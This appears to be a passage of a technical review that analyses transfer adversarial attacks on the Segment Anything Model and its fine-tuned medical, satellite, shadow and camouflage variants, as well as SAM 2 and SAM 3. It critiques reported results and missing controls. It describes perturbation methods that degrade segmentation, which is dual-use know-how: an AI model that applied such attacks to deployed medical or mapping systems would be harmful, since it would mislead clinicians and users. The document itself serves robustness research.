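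Even the full complex covers very little of the space of possible perturbations, because a tetrahedron has three dimensions while an image at SAM's input size has more than three million colour values. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that finding every region where two models' weaknesses overlap may be infeasible. VeSCA needs to find only one such region, but the argument that more dimensions make overlap more likely only weakly supports searching three at a time.

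## How much accuracy do medical, remote-sensing and other fine-tuned models lose?

The effects of these attacks range from near-total failure to a modest rise in errors. UMI-GRAT reduced the Dice score of a CT organ segmenter from 81.88 to 5.22, and VeSCA reduced a satellite model's recall of roads from 67.9% to 20.0%. A shadow detector still did far better than chance after either attack.

### The models and the rival attacks

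Xia et al. and Qin et al. attacked five models between them. Both set the perturbation budget at 10 and computed every attack on the public SAM. The image counts below are for whole collections.

| Task | Model | Change to SAM's encoder | Images | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | SAMed | LoRA | 3,779 CT slices | Xia and colleagues |
| Shadows | Shadow-SAM | Adapters | ISTD, 1,870 sets of images | Both groups |
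| Camouflaged objects | Camouflaged-SAM | Adapters | COD10K (5,066), CAMO (1,500), CHAMELEON (76) | Both groups, but only Xia and colleagues used COD10K |
| Roads | SAM-Road | Full fine-tuning | CityScale satellite images | Qin and colleagues |
| Objects named in text | Grounded SAM | None | SegInW | Qin and colleagues |

Most of the rival attacks come from research on image classifiers. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, PGN samples nearby images, ILPD targets intermediate features, and DMI-FGSM adds random transformations of the image to MI-FGSM. MANDA describes a region of perturbations with normal distributions and extends ANDA, a simpler attack that is also one of the rivals.

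### Organs in CT scans

The table gives Xia and colleagues' main results. In the camouflage columns, the first number is the structure measure, which falls when an attack succeeds, and the second is the mean absolute error, which rises.

| Attack | CT Dice | CT Hausdorff distance | Shadow BER | CAMO | CHAMELEON | COD10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 | 1.43 | 0.847 / 0.070 | 0.896 / 0.033 | 0.883 / 0.025 |
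| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 | 4.31 | 0.331 / 0.286 | 0.352 / 0.250 | 0.372 / 0.214 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 74.20 | 4.39 | 0.395 / 0.210 | 0.416 / 0.164 | 0.435 / 0.134 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 58.03 | 5.16 | 0.336 / 0.318 | 0.340 / 0.275 | 0.368 / 0.230 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 94.48 | 5.20 | 0.372 / 0.226 | 0.402 / 0.178 | 0.414 / 0.146 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 65.98 | 4.40 | 0.310 / 0.316 | 0.327 / 0.287 | 0.366 / 0.245 |
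| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 | 12.46 | 0.329 / 0.308 | 0.332 / 0.293 | 0.360 / 0.248 |
| UMI-GRAT + DMI-FGSM | 5.28 | 114.68 | 5.48 | 0.417 / 0.267 | 0.406 / 0.228 | 0.409 / 0.198 |
| UMI-GRAT + PGN | 9.62 | 115.87 | 33.98 | 0.353 / 0.306 | 0.332 / 0.296 | 0.358 / 0.262 |
| UMI-GRAT + BSR | 3.61 | 105.31 | 7.00 | 0.398 / 0.277 | 0.387 / 0.245 | 0.385 / 0.219 |
| UMI-GRAT + ILPD | 3.52 | 121.89 | 15.56 | 0.321 / 0.311 | 0.315 / 0.317 | 0.349 / 0.263 |

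When a predicted mask has the same area as the organ, the Dice score is the percentage of the organ that the mask covers. In that case, SAMed normally covers about 82% of an organ, MI-FGSM reduces this to 41%, and UMI-GRAT reduces it to 5%. BSR, the strongest rival to UMI-GRAT, reduces the Dice score to 25.7. PGN, the weakest attack in the table, nearly halves the original score.

The Hausdorff distance rose more than fivefold under UMI-GRAT. If SAMed had left every organ blank, there would be no outline to measure, so it was evidently still drawing masks, many of them far from the right place. Which attack is stronger sometimes depends on the score used. ILPD lowered Dice seven points further than MI-FGSM did but hardly changed the distance, and adding PGN to UMI-GRAT raised the distance but also raised Dice, to 9.62.

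Both scores are averages over organs. An average Dice of 40.83 could mean that SAMed did badly on every organ, or that it still outlined the liver well but missed the pancreas completely. These are very different failures for a hospital, but Xia and colleagues don't report scores for each organ. The breakdown matters little for the average of 5.22, which is too low for SAMed to have outlined any large organ well.

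The medical evidence is also limited to one model and one collection of abdominal scans, and Qin and colleagues did not test VeSCA on any medical model. Ding and colleagues' attack on SAM's most fragile module also caused large drops in accuracy on a medical model, so the UMI-GRAT result is less likely to be a fluke.

### Roads in satellite images

Qin and colleagues' main results include the only satellite model in either paper.

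| Attack | Shadow BER | CAMO | CHAMELEON | SAM-Road recall (%) | Grounded SAM mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.847 / 0.070 | 0.896 / 0.033 | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| Attack-SAM | 1.43 | 0.658 / 0.102 | 0.615 / 0.117 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01 | 0.372 / 0.249 | 0.342 / 0.223 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| ILPD | 4.60 | 0.346 / 0.312 | 0.338 / 0.295 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| BSR | 4.99 | 0.420 / 0.187 | 0.363 / 0.194 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
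| ANDA | 3.32 | 0.342 / 0.235 | 0.340 / 0.255 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| MANDA | 4.26 | 0.331 / 0.297 | 0.335 / 0.294 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.335 / 0.307 | 0.322 / 0.326 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.316 / 0.320 | 0.317 / 0.330 | 20.0 | 28.9 |

Although SAM-Road was fully fine-tuned, the MI-FGSM attack halved its recall. UMI-GRAT cut recall to about a third of its normal value, and VeSCA reduced it slightly more than UMI-GRAT did.

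The TOPO test measures how well roads stay connected, so these figures don't mean that 80% of the road surface disappeared from the map. If the model finds all of a road except a small gap in the middle, each sample point is connected to only half of the road, and recall falls to about 50% even though the model may have found 95% of the road's pixels. An attack that makes many small breaks can therefore lower this score a lot. The score suits route planning, where a broken road is useless, but it overstates the damage for someone who only wants to know roughly where the roads are.

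Recall also doesn't account for roads that the model predicts where none exist. Qin and colleagues don't report precision, so it isn't clear whether the maps produced under attack were sparse or full of false roads.

### Shadows

An error of 13.23 is about thirteen times the error on clean images, but only a quarter of the way from there to chance, which is 50. In Qin and colleagues' test, MI-FGSM raised the error about 4% of the way to chance. Even under attack, the fine-tuned detector had a far lower error than plain SAM, which scored 40.51 on clean images.

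The number of wrong pixels behind a balanced error rate of 13 depends on whether the detector misses shadow or marks shadow where there is none. In an image that is one-tenth shadow, a detector that misses 26% of the shadow and makes no other mistakes has a balanced error rate of 13, with only 2.6% of the pixels wrong. If it instead finds all the shadow but wrongly marks 26% of the unshadowed area, it has the same balanced error rate with 23.4% of the pixels wrong. Neither paper reports the error rates for shadow and non-shadow pixels separately.

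Only UMI-GRAT combined with PGN came near to breaking the shadow detector. It raised the error to 33.98, but to only about half that in the five-seed test. Adding BSR to UMI-GRAT weakened the attack, lowering the error from 12.46 to 7.00, and adding DMI-FGSM lowered it to 5.48. Xia and colleagues say that every rival attack improves overall when combined with UMI-GRAT. That holds on this task too, but UMI-GRAT alone was stronger than its combination with either BSR or DMI-FGSM.

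### Camouflaged objects and Grounded SAM

The camouflage model failed under almost every attack on the encoder. On COD10K, MI-FGSM alone reduced the structure measure from 0.883 to 0.372 and raised the mean absolute error from 0.025 to 0.214. If the model's maps were purely black and white, about a fifth of each picture would be wrong on average, compared with one fortieth without the attack.

Attacks more elaborate than MI-FGSM did little additional damage, and some did less. DMI-FGSM and BSR, which both transform the image, did more damage than MI-FGSM on CT scans but less on all three camouflage datasets. Perhaps MI-FGSM's gradients were already nearly right for the camouflage photographs, so varying the image only made them less accurate.

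MI-FGSM removed less than a fifth of Grounded SAM's mean average precision and VeSCA removed 44%, even though the model's unchanged SAM encoder might seem to make it the easiest target. The score also depends on Grounded SAM's separate detector, and the attack had to transfer between two sets of weights if the surrogate was a different size from Grounded SAM's encoder.

### Does the damage depend on the kind of image?

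Both groups explain their results by how closely the fine-tuned model's images resemble SAM's training photographs. Even a simple attack should therefore transfer on camouflage images, which are close to those photographs, while the choice of attack should matter more on CT scans and shadow images.

One way to check this is to ask how much of the full damage the simplest attack already does. On CT scans, MI-FGSM lowered Dice by 41.05 points and UMI-GRAT lowered it by 76.66, so MI-FGSM did 54% as much damage. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

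| Task and score | MI-FGSM's damage as a share of UMI-GRAT's (Xia and colleagues) | MI-FGSM's damage as a share of VeSCA's (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows, BER | 26% | 16% |
| CT scans, Dice | 54% | not tested |
| Grounded SAM, mAP | not tested | 41% |
| Roads, recall | not tested | 71% |
| CHAMELEON, mean absolute error | 83% | 64% |
| COD10K, mean absolute error | 85% | not tested |
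| CAMO, mean absolute error | 91% | 72% |

The shadow and camouflage results fit the explanation well. The contrast is even sharper on the structure measure, where MI-FGSM causes about 90% or more of the full damage on every camouflage dataset in both papers.

The satellite result fits less well. Qin and colleagues list CityScale among the datasets that differ most from SAM's training data, and they emphasise that VeSCA's relative lead is largest there. Yet MI-FGSM did 71% as much damage as VeSCA on CityScale, about the same share as on camouflage.

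It is also unclear whether the images themselves explain the difference in accuracy loss. The shadow and camouflage models both work on photographs and use the same adapter design and encoder size. The more obvious difference between them is the task. SAM learned to outline objects, and a camouflaged animal is an object, whereas a shadow is only a darker patch on another surface. Xia and colleagues mention both the images and the task, but nobody has varied one while holding the other constant. Testing on camouflaged objects in thermal images, for example, or on shadows and animals in the same photographs, would help to separate their effects.

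The choice of attack matters a good deal on some camouflage images. On the subset that Xia and colleagues used for their five-seed test, MI-FGSM raised the mean absolute error on COD10K to 0.23 and UMI-GRAT raised it to 0.40, with standard deviations below 0.01. The gap between the two attacks was 0.17, compared with 0.034 in the main results, so the near-tie in the main results may partly reflect which images were tested.

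### What VeSCA's 12.7% means

Qin and colleagues' abstract credits VeSCA with a 12.7% improvement over earlier attacks. The number comes from the road model, where the next-best attack, UMI-GRAT, left a recall of 22.96% and VeSCA left 20.05%:

$$\frac{22.96 - 20.05}{22.96} \approx 12.7\%$$

The actual difference between UMI-GRAT and VeSCA is 2.9 percentage points of recall. UMI-GRAT lowered recall by 44.9 points from the clean score and VeSCA lowered it by 47.9, which is 6.5% more damage. The published formula can also understate VeSCA's advantage. On Grounded SAM, it gives a gain of 10.3% over MANDA, while the damage rose by 17.5%.

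The 12.7% is also the largest of seven gains, one for each score in the results, and their average is about 6.2%. The introduction correctly describes it as "up to" 12.7%, but a reader of the abstract could easily take it for an average over five datasets.

VeSCA's gains on camouflage are between 1.2% and 4.5%, smaller than the differences between the two groups' experiments. Both groups report the same clean score on CAMO, yet MI-FGSM reduced the structure measure to 0.331 in Xia and colleagues' test and 0.372 in Qin and colleagues'. ILPD reduced it to 0.310 in the first test, lower than the 0.316 for VeSCA in the second. Qin and colleagues also omitted PGN and the combinations of UMI-GRAT with other attacks. VeSCA may well be the strongest attack on SAM-Road and Grounded SAM, but I see no good reason in the two papers to prefer it to UMI-GRAT or even ILPD on camouflage.

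### Medical models that share no weights

Attacks computed without SAM's public weights provide a baseline for judging how much those weights help an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) trained six networks from scratch on each of four collections of 3D scans. They computed attacks on each network and tested them on the other five and on SAM-Med3D, a promptable model that its developers trained on large collections of medical volumes. None of the six shares weights with SAM-Med3D.

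One of the four collections, BTCV, is also the source of SAMed's abdominal scans. (It contains 30 annotated scans. Xia and colleagues give its size as 3,779 scans, but that is the number of slices.)

Malik and colleagues used four attacks. Three were pixel attacks that changed each value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale: the single-step attack, a 20-step iterative attack called PGD, and CosPGD, a version of PGD designed for segmentation. The fourth, VAFA, changes the strength of different spatial frequencies within blocks of the scan, so it can alter broad gradations of brightness as well as fine detail.

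The pixel attacks worked well on the networks they were computed on and poorly on others. On BTCV, PGD lowered its own surrogate's Dice score by an average of 41.3 points, but it lowered the other networks' scores by an average of only 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the surrogate. Random Gaussian noise reduced scores by 0.7 points, so the weakest of these transfers was barely more harmful than noise. VAFA lowered the other networks' scores by 31.6 to 47.7 points.

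Malik and colleagues' supplement gives the scores for SAM-Med3D. Each range below covers all six surrogates.

| Scans | Dice after pixel attacks | Dice after VAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 71.6–73.3 | 65.2–67.4 |
| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 75.5–77.2 | 68.0–71.6 |
| Heart MRI (ACDC) | 58.9–63.6 | 43.3–47.0 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 34.8–38.3 | 36.3–40.0 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that pixel attacks do not transfer to SAM-Med3D and that VAFA transfers better. The supplement's table has no clean scores, but the scores under pixel attacks fall in narrow ranges, which supports the first conclusion. On BTCV, eighteen combinations of surrogate and pixel attack gave scores within two points of each other, as one would expect if none of them had much effect. VAFA lowered scores by 4 to 20 points more than the pixel attacks did on three of the collections, but it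 did no better than them on the tumour scans.

SAMed, by contrast, lost 41 points to MI-FGSM on images from the same abdominal collection. The difference may be because SAMed inherited SAM's encoder while SAM-Med3D inherited nothing from the surrogates, but the experiments also differ in other ways that favour the attack on SAMed. Malik and colleagues' pixel attacks target the predicted masks rather than an encoder's features, and they don't use momentum or any other technique meant to improve transfer. Their budget was 8, compared with 10 for the attack on SAMed. SAM-Med3D also processes volumes instead of slices, and Malik and colleagues attribute its robustness to the scale of its training.

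VAFA's results on the six networks show that an attack can do severe damage without shared weights, though those networks were trained on the same data as the victim. Most of VAFA's effect came from low frequencies. This could matter for the hospital model discussed earlier, because coarse, low-frequency changes would survive the resizing that might destroy a fine perturbation. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tested a frequency attack computed on SAM.

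### Aerial images without SAM

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, attacked nine segmentation networks that label land cover, such as buildings, trees and roads, in overhead images. ("Universal" here means that an altered image fools many networks, rather than that one pattern works on many images.) Their Mixup-Attack averaged ten training images and moved the target image's features towards those of the average in an early layer, where different networks tend to respond alike. It also pushed the surrogate towards wrong labels.

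On aerial photographs of the German town of Vaihingen, the Mixup-Attack, computed on the network FCN-8s, had reported success rates of 52% to 72% against eight other networks, compared with 20% to 32% for the plain iterative attack. On satellite images of Zurich, the rates were 26% to 53% for the Mixup-Attack and 15% to 32% for the plain attack.

The results include no rate for unaltered images, and even the weakest attacks score 17% or more on Vaihingen, so part of each figure may be errors the model would make anyway. Xu and Ghamisi also specify perturbation strength differently, so their results can't be compared directly with the losses on SAM-Road. Still, the gap between the two attacks is large. Pulling early features towards a mixture could substantially disrupt a satellite model even if it has no connection to SAM. Unlike the attacks on SAM, however, this method requires labelled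 images for the same task.

### How much of the damage comes from SAM's weights?

Xia and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both omit two controls. One is random noise with the same perturbation budget, which would show how much damage an arbitrary change of that size does. The other is the same attack computed on a network unrelated to SAM, which would show how much an attacker could do without SAM's weights. The missing noise control matters less for the largest effects. In Malik and colleagues' tests on the two collections of abdominal scans, noise lowered no network's score by more than 3.3 Dice points, so it is very unlikely to explain a loss of 77 points on SAMed.

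Attack-SAM gives a rough idea of how sensitive the other models are, because it is a structured perturbation with the same budget and should do at least as much damage as random noise. It raised the shadow detector's error by only 0.42, so that model isn't very sensitive, and the twelve-point rise under VeSCA must come from something more specific. On SAM-Road, however, Attack-SAM removed 20.8 points of recall, 43% of what VeSCA removed. Some of this loss probably reflects a real weakness inherited from the encoder. But small breaks lower the TOPO score so much that random noise might also reduce it noticeably. Results for random noise would have settled the question.

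A more serious gap is that neither paper tested an attack computed on a model unrelated to SAM, although the main claim in both is that fine-tuned models inherit risk from SAM. Attacks sometimes transfer between networks that share only their general design. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on an ImageNet classifier removed some of SAM's masks. If an attack computed on an ordinary vision transformer lowered SAMed's Dice score to 50, most of MI-FGSM's effect would have little to do with SAM. If it lowered the score only to 80, nearly all of the effect would come from the weights SAMed shares with SAM. UMI-GRAT's effect is much larger, so general transfer between networks is less likely to explain most of it, but it might explain part.

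*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on medical images with seven classifiers, three of them vision transformers. Attacks computed on one transformer succeeded against another more than 91% of the time on average, but this doesn't show how much accuracy a fine-tuned medical model would lose. The classifiers had learned ImageNet's categories and had no training on the medical tasks, so they would often be wrong about a chest X-ray even without an attack. Curl and colleagues count any wrong answer after the attack as a success. All six attacks that used a single surrogate, including the single-step one, had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen models, as one would expect if most of the errors were there before the attack.

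The effect of how developers adapted SAM is also hard to separate from the effects of the task, the images and the scores. The only LoRA model, SAMed, works on CT scans, the only fully fine-tuned model, SAM-Road, draws roads, and both adapter models work on photographs. These tasks and scores differ too much to show that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave a model equally exposed, even though SAM-Road lost half its recall to MI-FGSM and SAMed lost half its Dice score. The shadow and camouflage models use the same adapters, so the gap between them must come from the task, the images or the scores.

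### MedSAM and other untested models

The most obvious omission is MedSAM, a general-purpose medical version of SAM. Its developers fine-tuned it on 1,570,263 image-mask pairs from ten types of medical imaging, according to *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs Using Promptable Segment Anything Models*. *Enhanced Nuclei Segmentation and Classification via Category Descriptors in the SAM Model* reports that they updated the image encoder and mask decoder but kept SAM's prompt encoder fixed.

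There appears to be no published test of a transfer attack from SAM to MedSAM. Such a test would be informative because MedSAM combines features that existing experiments tested in separate models. It is a medical model like SAMed, but its developers retrained the whole encoder, as SAM-Road's did, and used far more data than either of those models. If UMI-GRAT worked as well on MedSAM as on SAMed, that would show that heavy retraining on medical images offers little protection. If it failed, the result on SAMed might apply only to models that change SAM lightly.

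The closest published work seems to be *Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods*, which attacked five models trained on breast ultrasound images. SAM, a lighter version of it, and TransUNet, which also uses transformers, were significantly more vulnerable than two convolutional networks, UResNet and DeepLabV3. This suggests that the weakness may come from the transformer architecture as much as from SAM's weights. However, the study doesn't test whether a perturbation computed on the public SAM transfers to a medical version.

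SAM-Road appears to be the only satellite-image model fine-tuned from SAM that anyone has attacked in this way. It is unusual because it outputs a graph of connected roads and its score depends on unbroken paths. A model that outlined buildings or flooded fields would be scored on area, so scattered errors along an edge would lower its score only slightly. Such a model could lose much less accuracy than SAM-Road even if the attack disturbed its encoder just as badly.

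## Does the attack carry over to other encoder sizes and newer versions of SAM?

A perturbation computed on the wrong size of SAM's encoder is less effective, but it usually still does serious damage to SAM itself. Attacks carry over less reliably to newer versions. SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, also follows objects through video, and SAM 3, released in 2025, finds objects by name. Several attacks designed for SAM have little effect on either. However, one pattern computed without SAM 2 cut SAM 2's accuracy by more than half on still images with point prompts, so a new encoder doesn't reliably prevent these attacks.

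### From one size of SAM to another

The three sizes of SAM's encoder share a design and a training set but no weights, because Meta trained them separately. Xia and colleagues computed attacks on each size and tested them on all three, using 500 random images from SA-1B. They ran SAM in its automatic mode, where it receives a grid of points and outlines everything it finds. Each cell gives the remaining mIoU in per cent, first for MI-FGSM and then for UMI-GRAT.

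| Surrogate | Tested on ViT-B | Tested on ViT-L | Tested on ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 5.23 / 2.21 | 24.12 / 9.27 | 34.96 / 15.41 |
| ViT-L | 21.11 / 23.05 | 4.03 / 2.40 | 25.10 / 28.67 |
| ViT-H | 29.35 / 25.26 | 24.71 / 18.12 | 6.51 / 2.25 |

With MI-FGSM, SAM scores about four to six times as high when the attacker guesses the wrong encoder size as when the guess is right. Xia and colleagues give no score for unaltered images, but SAM scored 77.21% on SA-1B images with point prompts in the *DarkSAM* tests. If its clean score in automatic mode is similar, even the weakest transfer in the table, from ViT-B to ViT-H with MI-FGSM, cut that score by about half.

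UMI-GRAT transferred much better than MI-FGSM from ViT-B, somewhat better from ViT-H, and slightly worse from ViT-L. Xia and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate is critical, but they don't explain the result for ViT-L. If the victim were equally likely to use any of the three sizes, UMI-GRAT would leave an average of 9.0% when computed on ViT-B, 15.2% on ViT-H and 18.0% on ViT-L. MI-FGSM would do best on ViT-L, leaving 16.7%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's size should therefore choose the surrogate based on the attack, or combine several sizes, which worked well for Lu and colleagues.

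The result from ViT-B to ViT-H may overstate how well UMI-GRAT transfers. Xia and colleagues prepared its universal starting pattern on ViT-H, so if they used the same pattern here, the attack on ViT-H began with information from the victim's weights. This probably isn't the main reason for the gain. The attack from ViT-L to ViT-H would have had the same advantage but did worse than MI-FGSM. The attack from ViT-B to ViT-L also improved greatly without any information from ViT-L.

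The paper's main results don't show what happens when the attacker guesses the encoder size wrong and the victim has also been fine-tuned. Xia and colleagues attacked the medical model, which uses ViT-B, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and ran their other experiments on one with 48 GB. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they used a smaller surrogate for the medical model, matching its size. If so, Dice fell to 5.22 when the attacker had guessed the size correctly.

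The three encoder sizes share no weights, so the table also makes it more likely that some of the damage to fine-tuned models comes from a general similarity between networks. Computing the attack on ViT-H and testing it on SAMed would help show how much of the damage depends on using the exact model that SAMed was fine-tuned from.

### Models that keep or imitate SAM's encoder

Shen, Li and Wang (2024) tested a wider range of victim models in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*. Their attack hides whatever lies in a chosen rectangle, no matter where in the rectangle the user clicks. The basic version lowers SAM's mask scores for a grid of points in the rectangle, using the same loss as Attack-SAM. On 200 SA-1B images, with rectangles a third of the image's width and height, it reduced the overlap with SAM's clean masks to 1.52% on ViT-B at a budget of 8. The same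 perturbations left an overlap of 40.75% on ViT-H.

To improve transfer, Shen and colleagues created T-RA. At each step, it makes several altered copies of the image, computes an update from each, and averages the updates. To make a copy, it adds random noise, splits the image into spatial frequencies, multiplies the strength of each by a random factor, and turns the result back into an image. Shen and colleagues reasoned that different encoders rely on different frequencies, so the copies could stand in for different victim models. At a budget of 8, T-RA computed on ViT-B reduced the overlap to 9.34% on ViT-H and 4.40% on ViT-L.

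Most of T-RA's improvement over the basic attack probably comes from the noise or the averaging rather than the frequency changes. With a budget of 4, the basic attack left an overlap of 43.32% on ViT-H. T-RA left 17.70% when the random factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, and only slightly more, 19.32%, when they ranged from 0.99 to 1.01, even though factors that close to 1 barely alter the image.

Shen and colleagues then tested T-RA, still computed on ViT-B, on other models that take prompts. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's weights and adds a small component to produce more accurate masks. The others have smaller or differently designed encoders with their own weights. The table gives the remaining overlap as a percentage.

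| Victim | Relation to SAM | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | Keeps the surrogate's own weights | 51.58 | 21.48 | 2.61 | 0.01 |
| HQ-SAM (L) | Keeps SAM's ViT-L weights | 69.25 | 36.25 | 22.60 | 31.47 |
| HQ-SAM (H) | Keeps SAM's ViT-H weights | 71.01 | 42.11 | 29.50 | 37.10 |
| MobileSAM | Small encoder trained to imitate SAM's | 72.92 | 52.65 | 57.01 | 58.40 |
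| FastSAM (S) | Different network trained on part of SA-1B | 40.06 | 35.14 | 25.74 | 21.42 |
| FastSAM (X) | Larger version of FastSAM | 67.51 | 60.15 | 55.38 | 37.78 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | Separate small encoder | 11.80 | 11.50 | 11.62 | 11.38 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | Smaller version of EfficientSAM | 8.06 | 7.92 | 7.75 | 7.13 |

Shared weights had the clearest effect on HQ-SAM (B). At budgets of 8 and above, it lost almost all of its overlap, and the only other model to fall below 20% was EfficientSAM. MobileSAM kept more than half of its overlap at every budget, even though its developers trained its encoder to reproduce SAM's embeddings. Evidently, two encoders can give similar embeddings for ordinary images and still respond differently to a perturbation.

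The EfficientSAM scores probably don't measure the attack's effect. They hardly change when the budget grows eightfold, and at a budget of 2 they are far below the score of HQ-SAM (B), which has the same encoder as the surrogate. Perhaps EfficientSAM's masks already differed from the reference masks before the attack.

Even without EfficientSAM, the order doesn't exactly follow shared weights. FastSAM, which is smaller and has none of SAM's weights, lost slightly more than HQ-SAM (H) at a budget of 8. Small models may be easier to disturb, and a test with random noise would have shown whether that was the reason.

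Shen and colleagues also tested the attack on Meta's public SAM demonstration site. They picked a few images by hand, perturbed them using ViT-B with a budget of 8, uploaded them and inspected the masks. Some of the attacks worked, but not at every point in the rectangle, and the site was more resistant than the models in their laboratory tests. They suggest that the site may preprocess images or use some countermeasure. A larger encoder on Meta's servers could also explain the difference. They couldn't run enough images through the web page to report a success rate, so the trial shows only that the attack can sometimes work on a live service.

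### Why a perturbation overfits to one encoder

In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why attacks transfer poorly between SAM's encoders. Their system uses a language model to turn a written instruction, such as a request to make segmentation fail, into a perturbation. For SAM, it generates the perturbation without using the image, so the perturbation is universal. They trained the system on SAM's ViT-B version and MobileSAM with a perturbation budget of 10.

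They found that the attacker's loss function made a large difference. Attacks with squared or absolute-error losses transferred poorly from ViT-B to ViT-H, while binary cross-entropy, a loss normally used to train yes-or-no classifiers, transferred much better. For a pixel with mask score $s$ that the attacker wants to turn into background, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$L(s) = \log(1 + e^{s}), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

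Attack-SAM's squared loss makes the attack depend more on the scale of one encoder's scores than cross-entropy does. If one encoder scores a pixel inside an object at 6 and another scores it at 12, cross-entropy gives a gradient of almost exactly 1 for both, while the squared loss gives 32 and 44. Sun and colleagues think this dependence makes the perturbation overfit.

That can't be the whole explanation, because absolute error on the raw scores also has a gradient that doesn't depend on their size. But for a pixel that already counts as background, with a score of −4, the cross-entropy gradient is only 0.02, so the pixel has little influence on the attack. Absolute error gives that pixel as much weight as one inside the object until its score reaches the target, which might waste much of the perturbation on background.

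The table shows the mIoU before and after the attack on ADE20K. Only the first row has the surrogate as the victim.

| Victim | Point prompts | Box prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, ViT-B | 50.3 → 2.9 | 72.8 → 27.4 |
| HQ-SAM, ViT-B | 46.0 → 4.5 | 66.3 → 32.0 |
| SAM, ViT-L | 53.3 → 18.8 | 73.9 → 48.4 |
| SAM, ViT-H | 53.6 → 21.5 | 74.5 → 46.9 |
| HQ-SAM, ViT-H | 52.4 → 18.9 | 69.4 → 40.9 |
| SAM 2, Large | 57.2 → 20.2 | 74.9 → 49.5 |

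With point prompts, SAM with a ViT-B encoder lost 94% of its score, and HQ-SAM with the same encoder lost 90%. The two models with ViT-H encoders lost 60% and 64%. In this test, a model built on SAM was about as vulnerable as the SAM encoder inside it, and HQ-SAM's extra component made little difference.

SAM 2 lost 65% with point prompts and 34% with box prompts, close to the 60% and 37% for SAM's ViT-H version. The attack therefore worked about as well on Meta's new encoder as on a larger encoder of the old kind. The pattern was less effective with box prompts on every model. Sun and colleagues also show the attack failing on ViT-H when a box surrounds a single-coloured object, such as an orange, and suggest that the box helps the model enough to find the outline.

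Sun and colleagues' comparison with rival attacks is less convincing. In their test on ADE20K, DarkSAM's pattern for point prompts lowered the score only from 50.3% to 43.2%, even on the model used to compute it, whereas *DarkSAM* reports a fall from 65.39% to 0.43%. They trained the pattern on SA-1B images, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that their version of DarkSAM was weaker than the original.

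### What SAM 2 changed

With SAM 2, the user can indicate an object in the first frame of a video, and the model then follows it. SAM 2 keeps the prompt and stores features from recent frames in a memory bank, then combines these features with those of each new frame it segments. It also has a new image encoder, which comes in several sizes.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that attacks designed for SAM were much less effective against SAM 2. With a perturbation budget of 10, DarkSAM reduced SAM's score by 98.25% on frames from two video datasets, but reduced SAM 2's by only 22.26%. If they computed new perturbations for SAM 2, these figures measure how well the method works on that model, not how well perturbations made for SAM transfer to it.

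They give two reasons for the difference. First, the stored prompt keeps guiding SAM 2 towards the object. When they computed a DarkSAM pattern on a video's first frame and added it to all later frames, segmentation did not get much worse, even at a budget of 32. Second, SAM 2 uses its memory of earlier frames to compensate for a damaged one. When they perturbed one frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still segmented it fairly well, but the mask deteriorated noticeably when they also disrupted the stored features of earlier frames.

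Zhou and colleagues' own attack, UAP-SAM2, computes one universal pattern to make SAM 2 confuse objects with background, push each frame's features away from their clean values, and make the features of neighbouring frames less alike. The attack draws prompts from 256 regions of the frame so that the pattern doesn't depend on where the user clicks. On three video datasets, it left the smallest version of SAM 2 with an average mIoU of 37.72%, compared with 58.82% for a version of DarkSAM that they adapted to SAM 2. Without an attack, SAM 2 averaged above 76% across their video and image tests.

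Memory can't be the main reason for DarkSAM's weakness, however, because DarkSAM did no better on still images. On single frames from the same three datasets, where there is no earlier frame to help, it left an average of 60.58%. UAP-SAM2 left 42.04%, so it kept most of its advantage when memory played no part. Zhou and colleagues mention SAM 2's architecture and more varied training data as other possible sources of robustness, which fit the still-image results better. Yet Sun and colleagues' pattern did more damage to SAM 2 on still images without using SAM 2's gradients. The datasets differ, but SAM 2's resistance evidently depends a good deal on the attack.

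### What SAM 3 changed

SAM 3 outlines every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow bus". It also estimates a presence score, which is how likely the image is to contain the named thing, and multiplies the score of every candidate mask by it. A low presence score can therefore remove all the masks, however accurate their outlines are.

Both attacks on SAM 3 lower this score with a universal pattern. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* introduces UCD, which has a budget of 8 and needs only 100 training images. It lowered average mask precision on five datasets from 59.43 to 18.73. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* introduces AdvPCS, which has a budget of 10 and trains on whichever text, point and box prompts are hardest to defeat. It lowered average mIoU on still images from 81.65% to 2.49%.

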